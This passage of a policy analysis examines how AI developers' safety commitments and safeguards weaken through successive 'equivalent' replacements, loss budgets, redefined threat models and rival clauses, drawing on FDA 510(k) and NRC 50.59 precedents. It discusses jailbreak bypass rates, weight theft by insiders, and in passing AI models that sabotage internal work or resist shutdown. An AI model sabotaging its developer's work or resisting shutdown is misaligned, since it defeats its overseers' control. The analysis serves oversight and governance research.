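In July 2008 the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup, without a clinical study. DePuy recalled the device in Australia in 2009 and worldwide in 2010. By then the joint registry for England and Wales had reported that about 13% of patients needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. *The 10-year outcomes of the ASR XL Acetabular System* (Jin, Ran and colleagues, 2019) found that 24% of 74 patients in China had needed repeat surgery after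 an average of about seven years.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the implant's predicates, and their predicates in turn, through 95 devices over more than five decades. The chain ended in three metal hips from before 1976. Surgeons had long since stopped using all three because patients who received them needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other hips. Under the rules of the time, even a device its maker had recalled could serve as a predicate, unless the FDA had ordered it off the market or a court had ruled against it.

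Gradual drift is only part of the explanation for this case, though people often cite it as an example of drift. The oldest devices in the chain were already bad, so using one of them as a fixed baseline would not have helped. The ASR XL also combined three features that earlier devices had only separately. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) explains that the manufacturer could match each feature to a different predicate, a method that Ardaugh and colleagues call a "split predicate". Nobody had tested the combination in patients. The same could happen if a developer took a classifier from one system and monitoring from another and cited each one's record, because safeguards that work well separately may leave a gap together.

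A cancer test shows more clearly how far a chain of predicates can move from its starting point. *Left to Their Own Devices* describes a 2008 test that identifies where a tumor originated. Its predicate was 2005 software that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders, and that software's predicate was a 1995 test for illegal drugs. All three use a computer to compare samples with a database. Experience with the drug test was no evidence that the cancer test worked well, though this doesn't show that the cancer test worked badly.

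The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to review the 510(k) process. In 2011 its committee concluded that 510(k) could not become a real test of safety and effectiveness as long as the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device. It recommended that Congress replace the process for moderate-risk devices once there was enough information to design a better one. The committee also noted that the FDA had found substantial equivalence in 99.5% of the 2005 to 2007 submissions with new technology on which it reached a decision. A test that almost every submission passes gives little reassurance, even though many of these may have deserved to pass.

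There are serious arguments for the 510(k) process. The Institute of Medicine committee did not believe there was a public-health crisis, and it didn't claim that many cleared devices were unsafe. Years of use in hospitals give some confidence in the older devices, and the process is faster and cheaper than full approval. Its supporters also pointed out that few of the cleared devices had undergone the most serious kind of recall. FDAnews' *IOM* (2011) reported that both the FDA and the industry opposed the proposal to abandon 510(k). The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Stifling Medical Device Innovation* argued that the FDA was already demanding too much data. In *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) accepted that laboratory and other non-clinical tests usually deal with the risk from small changes, though they worried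 about larger ones.

This is a reasonable defense for simple devices that change slowly. It is weaker for AI safeguards, which haven't been in use for decades and face opponents who adapt. The committee also found too little data on devices already in use to say much about their safety, so the lack of a visible crisis was limited evidence. The ASR XL's problems came to light because patients with failed hips go back to surgeons and registries count the operations, whereas someone who gets past an AI safeguard has a strong incentive to hide it.

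### A fixed baseline

One remedy is to compare each replacement with the original as well as with its immediate predecessor. *A victim of its own progress*, which discusses trials of migraine drugs, similarly recommends that researchers base margins at least partly on the original drug's results against a placebo, not only on the latest comparison between two drugs. A developer would keep its original classifier working and have testers attack it alongside each new candidate. If every replacement must score within 1 point of the original, ten small losses can't add up to 10 points.

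Comparing the first safeguard directly with the last is also more precise than adding up the results of separate tests. At a 5% bypass rate, one test with 10,000 attempts on each safeguard measures the difference between them to within about 0.6 percentage points either way. Errors accumulate over a chain of ten such tests, so the estimated total is accurate only to within about 1.9 points.

A developer that can foresee a series of reductions can test them all together. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* does this for courses of treatment by assigning patients to a range of durations in a single trial. This avoids the small loss that doctors would risk at each step if they tested and adopted shorter courses one after another. A developer could likewise test five sizes of classifier at once and compare them all with the largest.

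Keeping the original safeguard means maintaining something that may no longer protect anyone. Developers must also rebuild some safeguards, such as Anthropic's linear probe, to use them on a new model.

The original safeguard also becomes an easier standard to meet as attackers learn to beat it. Suppose it let through 5% of attempts at launch but lets through 30% now. A replacement that lets through 30% is no worse than the original is now, but it protects people much less than the original did at launch. The developer could instead hold the replacement to the 5% figure, but might then reject a good safeguard because attackers in general had improved. Reporting both comparisons would at least show how much of the change came from the attackers.

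A fixed baseline can also fail to protect later gains. If a developer has cut its bypass rate from 5% to 1%, a rule tied to the original rate would let it return to 5%. The baseline should therefore tighten when a safeguard improves but not loosen when one gets worse. The best score on record is likely to be partly luck, so retesting the best earlier safeguard is fairer than holding its successors to that score.

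### A loss budget

A cumulative loss budget limits the total decline over any number of changes. For example, a developer might let its bypass rate rise by at most 1 percentage point in total from a baseline of 5%. A replacement that raised the rate by 0.6 points would leave 0.4 for later ones. Once the budget was used up, the developer would have to improve its protection before it could weaken it again. US nuclear regulators also consider the cumulative effect when they allow small increases in risk.

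To enforce a total budget of 1 point, a developer can compare each candidate directly with the baseline and require it to be less than 1 point worse. Showing this takes about 10,000 attempts on each safeguard when the true loss is zero, and more as the true loss approaches the limit. Dividing the budget among the expected changes takes far more testing. With ten equal shares of 0.1 points, testing one change to that margin takes about a million attempts on each safeguard. The developer could instead subtract the upper end of each change's confidence interval from the budget. But with 10,000 attempts on each safeguard, a replacement that seemed exactly as good as the old one would still use 0.6 points, so the second such change would exceed the budget.

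A budget may also encourage developers to feel entitled to use the permitted loss. The first few cost cuts could use it all, leaving nothing for a later change with a much better justification, such as narrowing a filter that blocks medical students. The developer could still make that change if it first strengthened another safeguard against the same threat, but it would have to pay for both changes.

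## Weakening by changing what protection is measured against

A loss budget limits how far a developer's bypass rate may rise, but a developer can stay within it by changing what counts as a bypass. Any rule about levels of protection has this problem. The outcome-level rule, P(New, T) ≥ P(Old, T), is meaningful only if the threat model T is the same on both sides.

Suppose a developer estimates the yearly chance that someone steals its model's weights. It puts the chance at 2% for outside hackers, 1% for ordinary employees, and 5% for employees who can reach the systems that hold the weights, or about 8% in total. It then rewrites its threat model to leave out the employees with access, which lowers the total to 3% without changing the actual risk. If the developer now cuts its security budget and the risk from outside hackers doubles to 4%, the new total is 5%. This is lower than the original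 8%, even though the risk from all three groups has risen to 10%.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all made revisions that change a reference point of this kind. None of the four revisions discussed here switched off a safeguard by itself, so a rule that compared the safeguards in use before and after would have found nothing wrong. But a non-regression rule is supposed to protect commitments, and a commitment can become weaker while the safeguards stay the same. One way to check is to ask what is the weakest protection that each version of the text would allow. Write W(text, T) for that minimum. The outcome-level rule for promises is then

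W(New text, T) ≥ W(Old text, T)

with the old threat model on both sides. A developer that has always done more than it promised could pass the test of its safeguards and fail this one.

### Anthropic's narrower list of insiders

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to leave the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers it covers include criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees". In version 2.1 of the policy, from March 2025, Anthropic added a footnote about employees, promising controls against "most insider risk" and excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

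Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025. Anthropic kept the sentence about most attackers and left "internal employees" on the list, but in the footnote it now promised only to mitigate "basic insider risk". A basic insider is someone without access to the systems that process model weights. Anyone who has such access, or can request it for a limited time, counts as a sophisticated insider. The standard excludes sophisticated insiders and anyone a state has compromised. About a week later, the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 standard, and Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) used the narrower list.

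Anthropic reasoned that the threats behind the standard don't depend much on employees. For weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause that than a theft. Few employees were in a position to steal the weights. The standard also applied to models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. The main worry about those models was that they would sabotage work inside the company, which requires no theft. On its website, Anthropic called the change "a minor revision".

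The point about jailbreaks is reasonable, but the number of potential thieves is the wrong measure of the risk, because one employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model. Critics pointed out that outsiders didn't know how many employees had access, and that the policy didn't define "systems that process model weights". If most of the technical staff had access to such systems, the exclusion was large. Hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account, so it is hard to see how a company can be highly protected against organized criminals, who are still on the list, if it isn't protected against misuse of that access.

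Some critics suspected that Anthropic had changed the text because it couldn't meet the old version in time. Karnofsky thought that covering employees with authorized access was unrealistic in the time available, which gives this suspicion some support. His view doesn't prove a breach, since the company could have relied on temporary measures until the text changed.

Protection against insiders probably improved that month. Anthropic described a system, one of more than 100 new controls, that requires any employee who needs the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expires. Because the standard had just stopped covering these employees, Anthropic could let this protection against them decline without breaking its promise.

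The narrower footnote also affected a later dispute. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that the company had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, which would include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. One reply was that the May revision had put this scenario out of scope. A counterargument was that staff at another company's data center are not Anthropic's insiders. The revision doesn't settle whether they are, so it is unclear how much it excludes.

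This revision would have passed an outcome-level rule that applied only to safeguards. It would have failed one that applied to the promise and judged both versions against the March threat model, because the old text required protection against most employees with access and the new text does not. Anthropic could still have argued for the change under that rule by keeping those employees in the threat model and trying to show that they add so little to the risk of a weapons attack that the loss of protection falls within the margin. Others could then have challenged its estimate, but nobody has to produce an estimate once those employees are removed from the threat model.

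### Google DeepMind's missing "2x"

A threshold determines when a developer must strengthen its safeguards, so a looser threshold can delay protection without changing any safeguard. Google DeepMind's framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without extra precautions. One concerns AI that speeds up AI research. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the old definition referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0, from September 2025, changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

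The revision removed both the figure and the dates, and removing the dates may matter more. Suppose AI progress ran at a rate of 1 a year from 2020 to 2024, then 1.5 in 2025 and 2 in 2026. Under the old wording, the 2026 rate is exactly twice the 2020–2024 rate and matches the example. Under the new wording, "historical rates" could mean the average from 2020 to 2025, which is 1.08, and the 2026 rate is only 1.85 times that. If it means the average of the previous two years, which is 1.25, the ratio falls to 1.6. Each year of acceleration becomes part of the baseline Google uses to judge the next year, much as a slightly worse drug can become the standard for the next trial.

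In Google's defense, "e.g." marked the figure as an example, not a strict limit. AI progress is also hard to measure, and a precise number can give the false impression that someone knows how to apply it. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its preset capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Google's revision also added a level for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to models that might resist shutdown, so SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025) could fairly present it as stronger oversight. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 update added earlier tracking of some risks and a higher security standard against misuse.

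The framework as a whole may therefore be stronger. But it is misleading to call this definition "sharpened", because it became vaguer in two places.

Other developers have included figures in thresholds of this kind. OpenAI sets its Critical level for AI self-improvement at a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. In 2025 Anthropic set one of its thresholds at two years of progress in a single year, measured against the average rate for 2018–2024. It estimated that rate at 35-fold a year in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, so two years' worth came to roughly 1,000-fold.

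Anthropic has since changed its baseline too. Its July 2026 test for dramatic acceleration requires progress at twice both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate "in the absence of significant AI contributions". This is harder to meet than the old test if any such sustained rate exceeded the 2018–2024 average. But Anthropic leaves AI-driven progress out of the historical comparison, which prevents part of the drift that Google's wording allows.

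An outcome-level rule would probably have missed Google's change, because every model had the same safeguards on the day it took effect as the day before. The loss would come later, if a model doubled the pace of research and Google decided that this wasn't substantial. To catch it in advance, someone would have to apply both texts to hypothetical models, such as ones that speed up research 1.5, 2 and 3 times, and compare the safeguards each text requires. For the model that doubles the pace, the old text points clearly to the stronger safeguards, while the new one leaves room for argument. Google could still reply that the old text never strictly required them, because it said "e.g."

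### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI's first framework limited what it could release based on the risk score it gave its own model. The April 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer creates or releases a system with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the risk to the world and limit how much its own safeguards can reduce that risk.

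This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what would exist without it. The argument makes sense in simple cases. If anyone can get a set of instructions from a rival's chatbot, refusing to provide them achieves little and may inconvenience legitimate users. But the marginal risk is often hard to work out, even when both companies' bypass rates are known.

Suppose 1,000 people want dangerous help and try both chatbots. The rival's gives it to 300 of them and OpenAI's to 50. OpenAI then relaxes its safeguards, so that its chatbot helps 200. If everyone who can get past OpenAI's safeguards can also get past the rival's, the total is 300 before and after, and the change does no harm. If success with one chatbot is unrelated to success with the other, the totals are

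Before: 1,000 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.70) = 335

After: 1,000 × (1 − 0.80 × 0.70) = 440

The same change adds nobody in the first case and 105 people in the second. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how much the two systems' weaknesses overlap, and OpenAI can't easily test that when a rival's safeguards are unpublished.

Anthropic had a similar clause earlier. Its 2023 policy, according to GovAI, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor on course to cause an imminent global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened the clause in an October 2024 footnote, which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* lists among the new text. The broader clause lasted until the 2026 rewrite.

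| | Anthropic's clause (2024) | OpenAI's clause (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | OpenAI rigorously confirms that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards |
| Added risk | Anthropic expects its own contribution to be small | No meaningful increase in the overall risk of severe harm |
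| Public statement | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including Anthropic's | Acknowledge the adjustment |
| Lowest level allowed | None stated | More protective than the rival |
| Further duty | Press the US government for regulation | Share information to show that its safeguards are still better than the rival's |

OpenAI's conditions are stricter in most respects. It can't act on a forecast, and it has to stay ahead of the rival. That last condition can also push its safeguards back up, because OpenAI has to improve if the rival does. But it ties OpenAI's minimum to the least careful company in the market. If OpenAI had been holding its bypass rate at 5% and a rival's was 30%, a rate of 29% would satisfy this condition. Other developers with similar clauses could follow, and they could all end up close to the level of the least careful one. The condition about overall risk is supposed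 to prevent this, but it depends on the kind of estimate that gave 0 and 105 above.

A company in this position has a strong incentive to choose the lower estimate. GovAI warned that Anthropic's clause would reward the company for arguing that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. This objection applies equally to OpenAI.

A part of OpenAI's framework that gets less attention has the internal safety group consider "the baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models that have crossed the thresholds, when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release. Unlike the clause on rivals, this part doesn't require OpenAI to make a public acknowledgment or stay ahead of the rival. OpenAI may intend the baseline only as background, but read literally, this part means a careless rival could lower what counts as sufficient without anyone invoking the clause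 on rivals. OpenAI avoids this problem when it measures how much a model helps novices make weapons, because it compares the model with the tools of 2021, which no later release can change.

Whether an outcome-level rule would forbid a reduction under these provisions depends on whose protection it measures. If P covers only OpenAI's own models, the rule forbids the change in the example, since the share of people who get help from OpenAI rises from 5% to 20%. If P covers the total risk from all developers, the rule might permit it. Measuring the developer's own models is better, because the developer controls them and can test them. A rule could still include an exception for reckless rivals, but the developer would then have to invoke it openly.

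### From Anthropic's risk to everyone's

In 2025 Anthropic still described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Under the policy, if the company needed ASL-3 safeguards and couldn't put them or an equivalent temporary measure in place, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place.

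Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this with the split between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. Security against state-backed thieves, roughly RAND's SL4, is now only a recommendation. GovAI describes the change as a reversal of the default. Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and could lower it if rivals didn't keep up. It now starts from a lower level and will raise it if rivals do the same or if Anthropic has a clear lead. When nobody can tell what rivals are doing, the policy now requires the lower level instead of the higher one.

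Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, in which parties acting alone can't achieve what they could achieve together. If only the careful companies stop, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

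Anthropic also gave more practical reasons. Its models now pass most quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. More powerful models come out before longer laboratory studies finish. Because the evidence was ambiguous and the political climate was hostile to regulation, Anthropic doubted that reaching a threshold would persuade anyone else to act. A single company may also be unable to implement some of the strictest safeguards. RAND describes SL5 security as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

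The collective action argument depends on a comparison of risks. Let r be the risk that the careful company's own models add if it continues, and s the amount by which its presence lowers the risk from everyone else. Continuing makes the world safer only if s is greater than r. A pause might also alarm governments into acting. If this would lower the risk by g, continuing is better only if

s > r + g

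All three are very hard to estimate, and r should grow as models become more capable. The old policy limited r, at least in principle. Under the new argument, a company can accept a larger r if it believes s is larger still. Every developer can also believe it is the careful one whose absence would make things worse, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

The argument could still be right. If rivals with no safeguards are going to overtake a company within months, s could easily be greater than r. But the argument relies on the company to judge its own importance, which companies are likely to overestimate.

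The two GovAI researchers who reviewed the rewrite began with a rather negative view and became more positive. They still think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A real pause would also have been a credible signal of danger, whereas a report that admits high risk but justifies deployment will not get the same reaction. They worry that other companies will copy the retreat but not the new transparency measures. They also argue that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if the problem really is one of collective action, and that it could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

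However, the researchers doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and the clause about rivals had already made the promise conditional. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. Its new risk reports must also cover some models it uses only internally and explain why it chose to proceed. If that decision rests partly on marginal risk, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the report. The researchers concluded that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company wouldn't keep. This seems right, but a promise that a company will probably break can still influence it, because breaking it is embarrassing.

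Press coverage was harsher. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* noted that the rewrite came out the same day as reports that the US defense secretary was pressing Anthropic to give the military unrestricted access to its models. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, since Karnofsky says the rewrite had taken a year. Anthropic later clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should, but that freedom was never in doubt and gives outsiders nothing to rely on.

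An outcome-level rule applied to safeguards in use would have allowed the rewrite, because Anthropic didn't lower any of them. The same rule applied to promises would have forbidden the rewrite, because the new text allows Anthropic to deploy a future model that the old text would have made it hold back. Anthropic might answer that the total risk to the world had not increased. Testing that claim would require comparing what happens if Anthropic pauses with what happens if it doesn't, and only one of those can be observed. A rule about total risk would therefore be almost impossible to enforce against a single developer.

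### Open and disguised weakening

Anthropic writes that it could have defined the safeguards for its next safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. The levels would have kept their names, and the company could have announced that it had met them. Instead, it told readers what it was giving up and why.

The first approach would have been disguised weakening, in which a developer changes what a commitment refers to but presents it as unchanged or improved. The second is open weakening, in which the developer acknowledges that it is promising less. The difference is whether readers can tell that the commitment is weaker, so weakening can be disguised even if nobody meant to mislead. For example, a team that has added several protections may sincerely describe the revised commitment as sharper and forget that it removed a figure.

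Companies also vary in how openly they make these changes. Google disguised the change to its research threshold with an announcement that misled readers. Anthropic was partly open about the change to its insider footnote. It published the old and new scope, a marked-up copy and its reasons, but it called the change minor and left "internal employees" on the list of attackers, so a reader who stopped at the list would think the standard still covered all of them.

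A developer can disclose a change in one document and omit it from another. Anthropic's 2023 policy promised to define the next safety level, ASL-4, before the company had models at ASL-3. In the changelog to version 2.1, Anthropic said it had decided not to maintain a commitment of this kind, because thresholds don't come in neat groups. The summary on its website mentioned only the replacement, a new "general commitment" to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticized the company for leaving the removal out of the main version history.

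Large, open revisions can also hide smaller changes. In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up its unilateral pause. But as GovAI noticed, it also removed nuclear and radiological risks and all mention of cyber operations, without giving a reason. Cyber operations had been the only entry on a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Zhu, who counted unannounced changes across developers' frameworks, found that Anthropic never mentioned dropping its commitment to keep such a list. Six months after the rewrite, OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Anthropic may have had good grounds for the removal, but readers could not assess them, and most were focused on the argument about the pause.

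Open weakening can do more damage than disguised weakening. Dropping the pause, for example, matters far more than deleting "2x". But people can respond to an open change. Critics can dispute the collective action argument, customers and employees can decide whether they still trust the company, and governments can stop relying on the promise. After a disguised change, people keep relying on a promise that no longer exists.

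A non-regression rule can make this worse if it forbids visible retreats but does not cover changes of definition. Such a rule would have prohibited Anthropic's open rewrite but allowed the company to define the next safety levels in ways that were easy to meet. A developer that could no longer keep a promise would then have a good reason to redefine it.

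## Who decides that a replacement is equivalent, and on what evidence

AI companies have nearly always judged for themselves whether their new safeguards and definitions protect people as well as the old ones did. A company knows its own safeguards better than anyone else does, but it also saves money if a cheaper replacement is judged equivalent.

### Four ways to decide

A developer can decide alone, with or without publishing its reasons, or have an outsider review its decision. A rule can also require an authority to approve the change first. The choice matters most when the evidence is unclear, as in the test where attackers got past an old safeguard 10 times in 200 and past its replacement 16 times. With those results, the developer can go ahead if critics have to prove that protection fell, but not if the developer has to prove that it didn't.

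| Arrangement | Burden of proof | While the question is open |
|---|---|---|
| Developer decides alone | On critics, who rarely have the data | The new safeguard is in use |
| Developer decides and publishes reasons | On the developer to explain, then on critics to find a flaw | The new safeguard is in use |
| Outsider reviews | On the developer to supply evidence, and on the reviewer to find what is wrong with it | Depends on whether the review comes before or after the change |
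| Authority approves first | On the developer | The old safeguard stays in use |

Requiring approval before a safeguard is replaced can do harm as well as prevent it, because the old safeguard stays in use during the review. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, the old safeguard lets 5% through, and a review takes 60 days. If the replacement lets 8% through, using it during the review adds about five successful attempts. If it lets 1% through, keeping the old safeguard during the review allows about seven more than switching immediately. Prior approval therefore protects people when most proposals are meant to cut costs, but it can expose them to harm when most are repairs to safeguards that attackers have already beaten.

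Whoever judges the claim also needs to see every test, not only the one the developer likes best. In a well-run non-inferiority test, a replacement that is worse by the full margin has a 2.5% chance of passing. If the developer runs ten independent tests and publishes the most favorable, the chance that at least one is a pass is

1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 0.22

or 22%. Someone who reads only the published test can't detect this. A reviewer with access to the developer's records could, and a reviewer who can attack both safeguards afresh depends much less on the records.

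### How US nuclear plants divide the decision

A US mine operator needs the government's agreement for each departure from a safety standard. That would be slow for a nuclear plant, where engineers change equipment and procedures all the time, so since 1962 US rules have let nuclear operators make some changes without that agreement. The current rule is *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59). The baseline is the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the equipment, the procedures and the calculations that show the plant can cope with accidents.

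An operator needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for any change that would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident, the likelihood that important equipment fails, or the consequences of either. It also needs approval if the change could cause a new type of accident or an equipment failure with a new kind of result, or would exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material. The operator has to consider each accident in the report separately, so it can't offset a higher chance of one with a lower chance of another.

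A further criterion covers the methods the operator used in its safety analysis. The operator may adjust a method if the results stay essentially the same or become more cautious, and it may switch to a method that the NRC has approved for the purpose. Any other change of method needs NRC approval. This prevents an operator from making a plant look safer by choosing a more favorable way to calculate risk. Under a similar rule for AI, Anthropic would have needed outside approval before it stopped counting employees with access to its model weights among the attackers its security standard covers.

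For each change it makes without NRC approval, the operator must write an evaluation explaining why approval wasn't needed. At least every 24 months, it must send the NRC a brief description of these changes and a summary of each evaluation. The operator has the burden of proof for both large and small changes, but nobody outside the company has to check the proof for small changes before they are made.

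The operator only has to decide whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) needs to review a change, not whether the change is safe. The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), which rewrote the rule, dropped the term "unreviewed safety question" because it had led people to confuse the two questions. The distinction would be useful at an AI company too, because staff who feel pressure to conclude that a cheaper classifier is good enough may find it easier to say that the change is big enough for someone else to check.

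Some work can continue while approval is pending. An operator may install and test new equipment if those steps don't themselves require approval, but it can't put the equipment into use until the NRC agrees, and it bears the loss if the NRC refuses. An AI developer could likewise build a new classifier and run it in a shadow deployment during the review.

### From any increase to a "minimal" one

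Before 1999, a nuclear plant operator needed approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a change if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased". Read literally, this covered even the possibility of a tiny increase. Almost any change to a complicated plant might raise some risk slightly, and nobody can estimate accident risks precisely enough to rule that out, so even trivial changes would have needed approval. Many operators preferred a looser reading, under which each company decided for itself which increases were too small to count. According to an NRC staff paper (1999), the commissioners directed in March 1998 that the new rule should allow "minimal" increases.

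The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, then wrote guidance that puts numbers on "minimal", and the NRC endorsed it in its *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000). Where an operator can calculate the effect, the frequency of an accident may rise by up to 10%, and the likelihood of an equipment malfunction may rise by less than a factor of two. For consequences, the limit depends on how much room is left. If D is the radiation dose that the operator currently calculates for an accident and L is the regulatory limit, the dose may rise by up to

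0.1 × (L − D)

Suppose D is 5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and L is 25. The operator may make a change that raises the dose by 2 rem, to 7. The rule counts earlier changes as part of the safety analysis report, so the next change starts from 7 and may add 1.8. Each change can use up a tenth of the remaining room, so after ten changes the dose could be

25 − 20 × 0.9¹⁰ = 18 rem

The dose has more than tripled without any single change needing approval, although it would never reach the limit and the guidance sets lower ceilings for some accidents. With a fixed baseline, the dose could not have passed 7. The NRC considers cumulative effects when it reviews certain risk-based changes itself, but the baseline still moves for changes that operators make on their own.

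The rule may soon become looser. In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting operators use estimates of a plant's overall risk, such as the frequency of damage to the reactor core, to show that an increase is no more than minimal. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency would also let operators change some methods of analysis without approval if they follow an approved program for checking their models. The NRC argues that modern tools are better at distinguishing the changes that matter. That is probably true, but a plant-wide figure could hide an increase in one kind of accident behind a decrease in another. The proposal partly addresses this by also requiring operators to consider safety margins and whether the plant still has several independent layers of protection.

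### A replacement that failed

Southern California Edison relied on its own judgment under 50.59 when it replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant between 2009 and 2011. The new generators differed from the old ones in several ways, including the number of thin tubes that carry hot, radioactive water from the reactor. Edison obtained approval for some related license changes but concluded that the new design itself didn't need approval.

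In January 2012, less than a year after the second set went into service, a tube leaked. Inspections found that tubes had been vibrating against one another and wearing out far faster than expected. The manufacturer's computer model had badly underestimated how fast steam would flow around them. The leak released too little radiation to endanger the public, but Edison never restarted either reactor, and in June 2013 it announced that the plant would close permanently. The NRC later cited Edison for failing to verify the design adequately.

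Edison was clearly wrong that the new generators would work as well as the old ones. It is less clear whether Edison broke the rule by not asking for approval, and NRC officials disagreed. In 2014 the agency's inspector general reported that NRC inspectors had examined Edison's evaluation in 2009 and missed an opportunity to find its weaknesses. Prior approval might not have prevented the failure, because reviewers would still have had to notice the error in the manufacturer's model, but it would have given them a reason to look for errors before the plant depended on the new generators.

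### Emergency plans

The NRC has a stricter rule for emergency plans, which cover things like alerting the public and deciding who does what after an accident. Section 50.54(q), in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, lets an operator change its plan without NRC approval only if its analysis shows that the change doesn't reduce the plan's effectiveness, even minimally. The operator must then send the NRC a summary of the analysis within 30 days.

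To make a change that would reduce the plan's effectiveness, the operator must apply for a license amendment, give its reasons, and explain why the weaker plan would still meet the NRC's standards. The NRC then decides whether the remaining protection is enough.

Under a procedure like this, an AI developer that can't keep a promise could ask an authority to release it instead of redefining the promise, though this works only if the authority sometimes refuses. If Anthropic had needed such a release from its promise to pause, someone else would have judged its argument about reckless rivals.

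### What the law requires of AI developers

California's frontier AI law, SB 53 (Business and Professions Code, section 22757.12), requires large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

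The developer still decides, and the new framework can take effect before the developer publishes its reasons. The justification doesn't have to show that protection stayed the same. A developer could justify a change by writing that a safeguard cost too much. The duty also covers only changes to the framework's text, not changes to the safeguards themselves. If the framework requires only "a classifier", a developer can switch to a cheaper one without justifying the switch under this provision. It would have to publish summaries of its risk assessments when it next released a new or substantially modified model, but these needn't compare the two classifiers.

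Companies may also keep their most demanding promises outside the document they write for regulators. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit the laws in California and the EU. Its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. If the duty to justify changes covers only the compliance document, a company could weaken its more ambitious promises without having to justify the change.

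The EU's rules come closer to a test of equivalence. Developers can sign the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) to help demonstrate that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Each time signatories update a framework, they must explain in a changelog what changed and why, and give the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming the update. They must also reassess each framework at least once a year, or sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate, for example because a safeguard has become much less effective.

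The code lists specific security measures, but a developer may use alternatives that achieve the same objectives. It must justify them in a report to the AI Office, prepared before it puts the model on the market. This puts the burden of proof on the developer and allows it to adopt better measures. But an alternative only has to meet the objective, not match the measure the developer used before, so a developer could replace a measure that exceeds the objective with a weaker one that just meets it.

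Developers can also claim that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which is in effect a claim of equivalence. If the claim holds, they no longer have to give outside evaluators free access to the model for monitoring after release. They must explain to the AI Office how both models meet the criteria, but they don't have to wait for the office to accept the explanation. A false claim would be harmful because it would exclude some of the people best placed to discover the mistake.

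### What developers' own accounts leave out

Published reasons help outsiders only if outsiders can tell what has changed. To find out how often they can, Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers, covering 710 commitments. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered the scope of a commitment, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the developer had to disclose, or what followed from a result.

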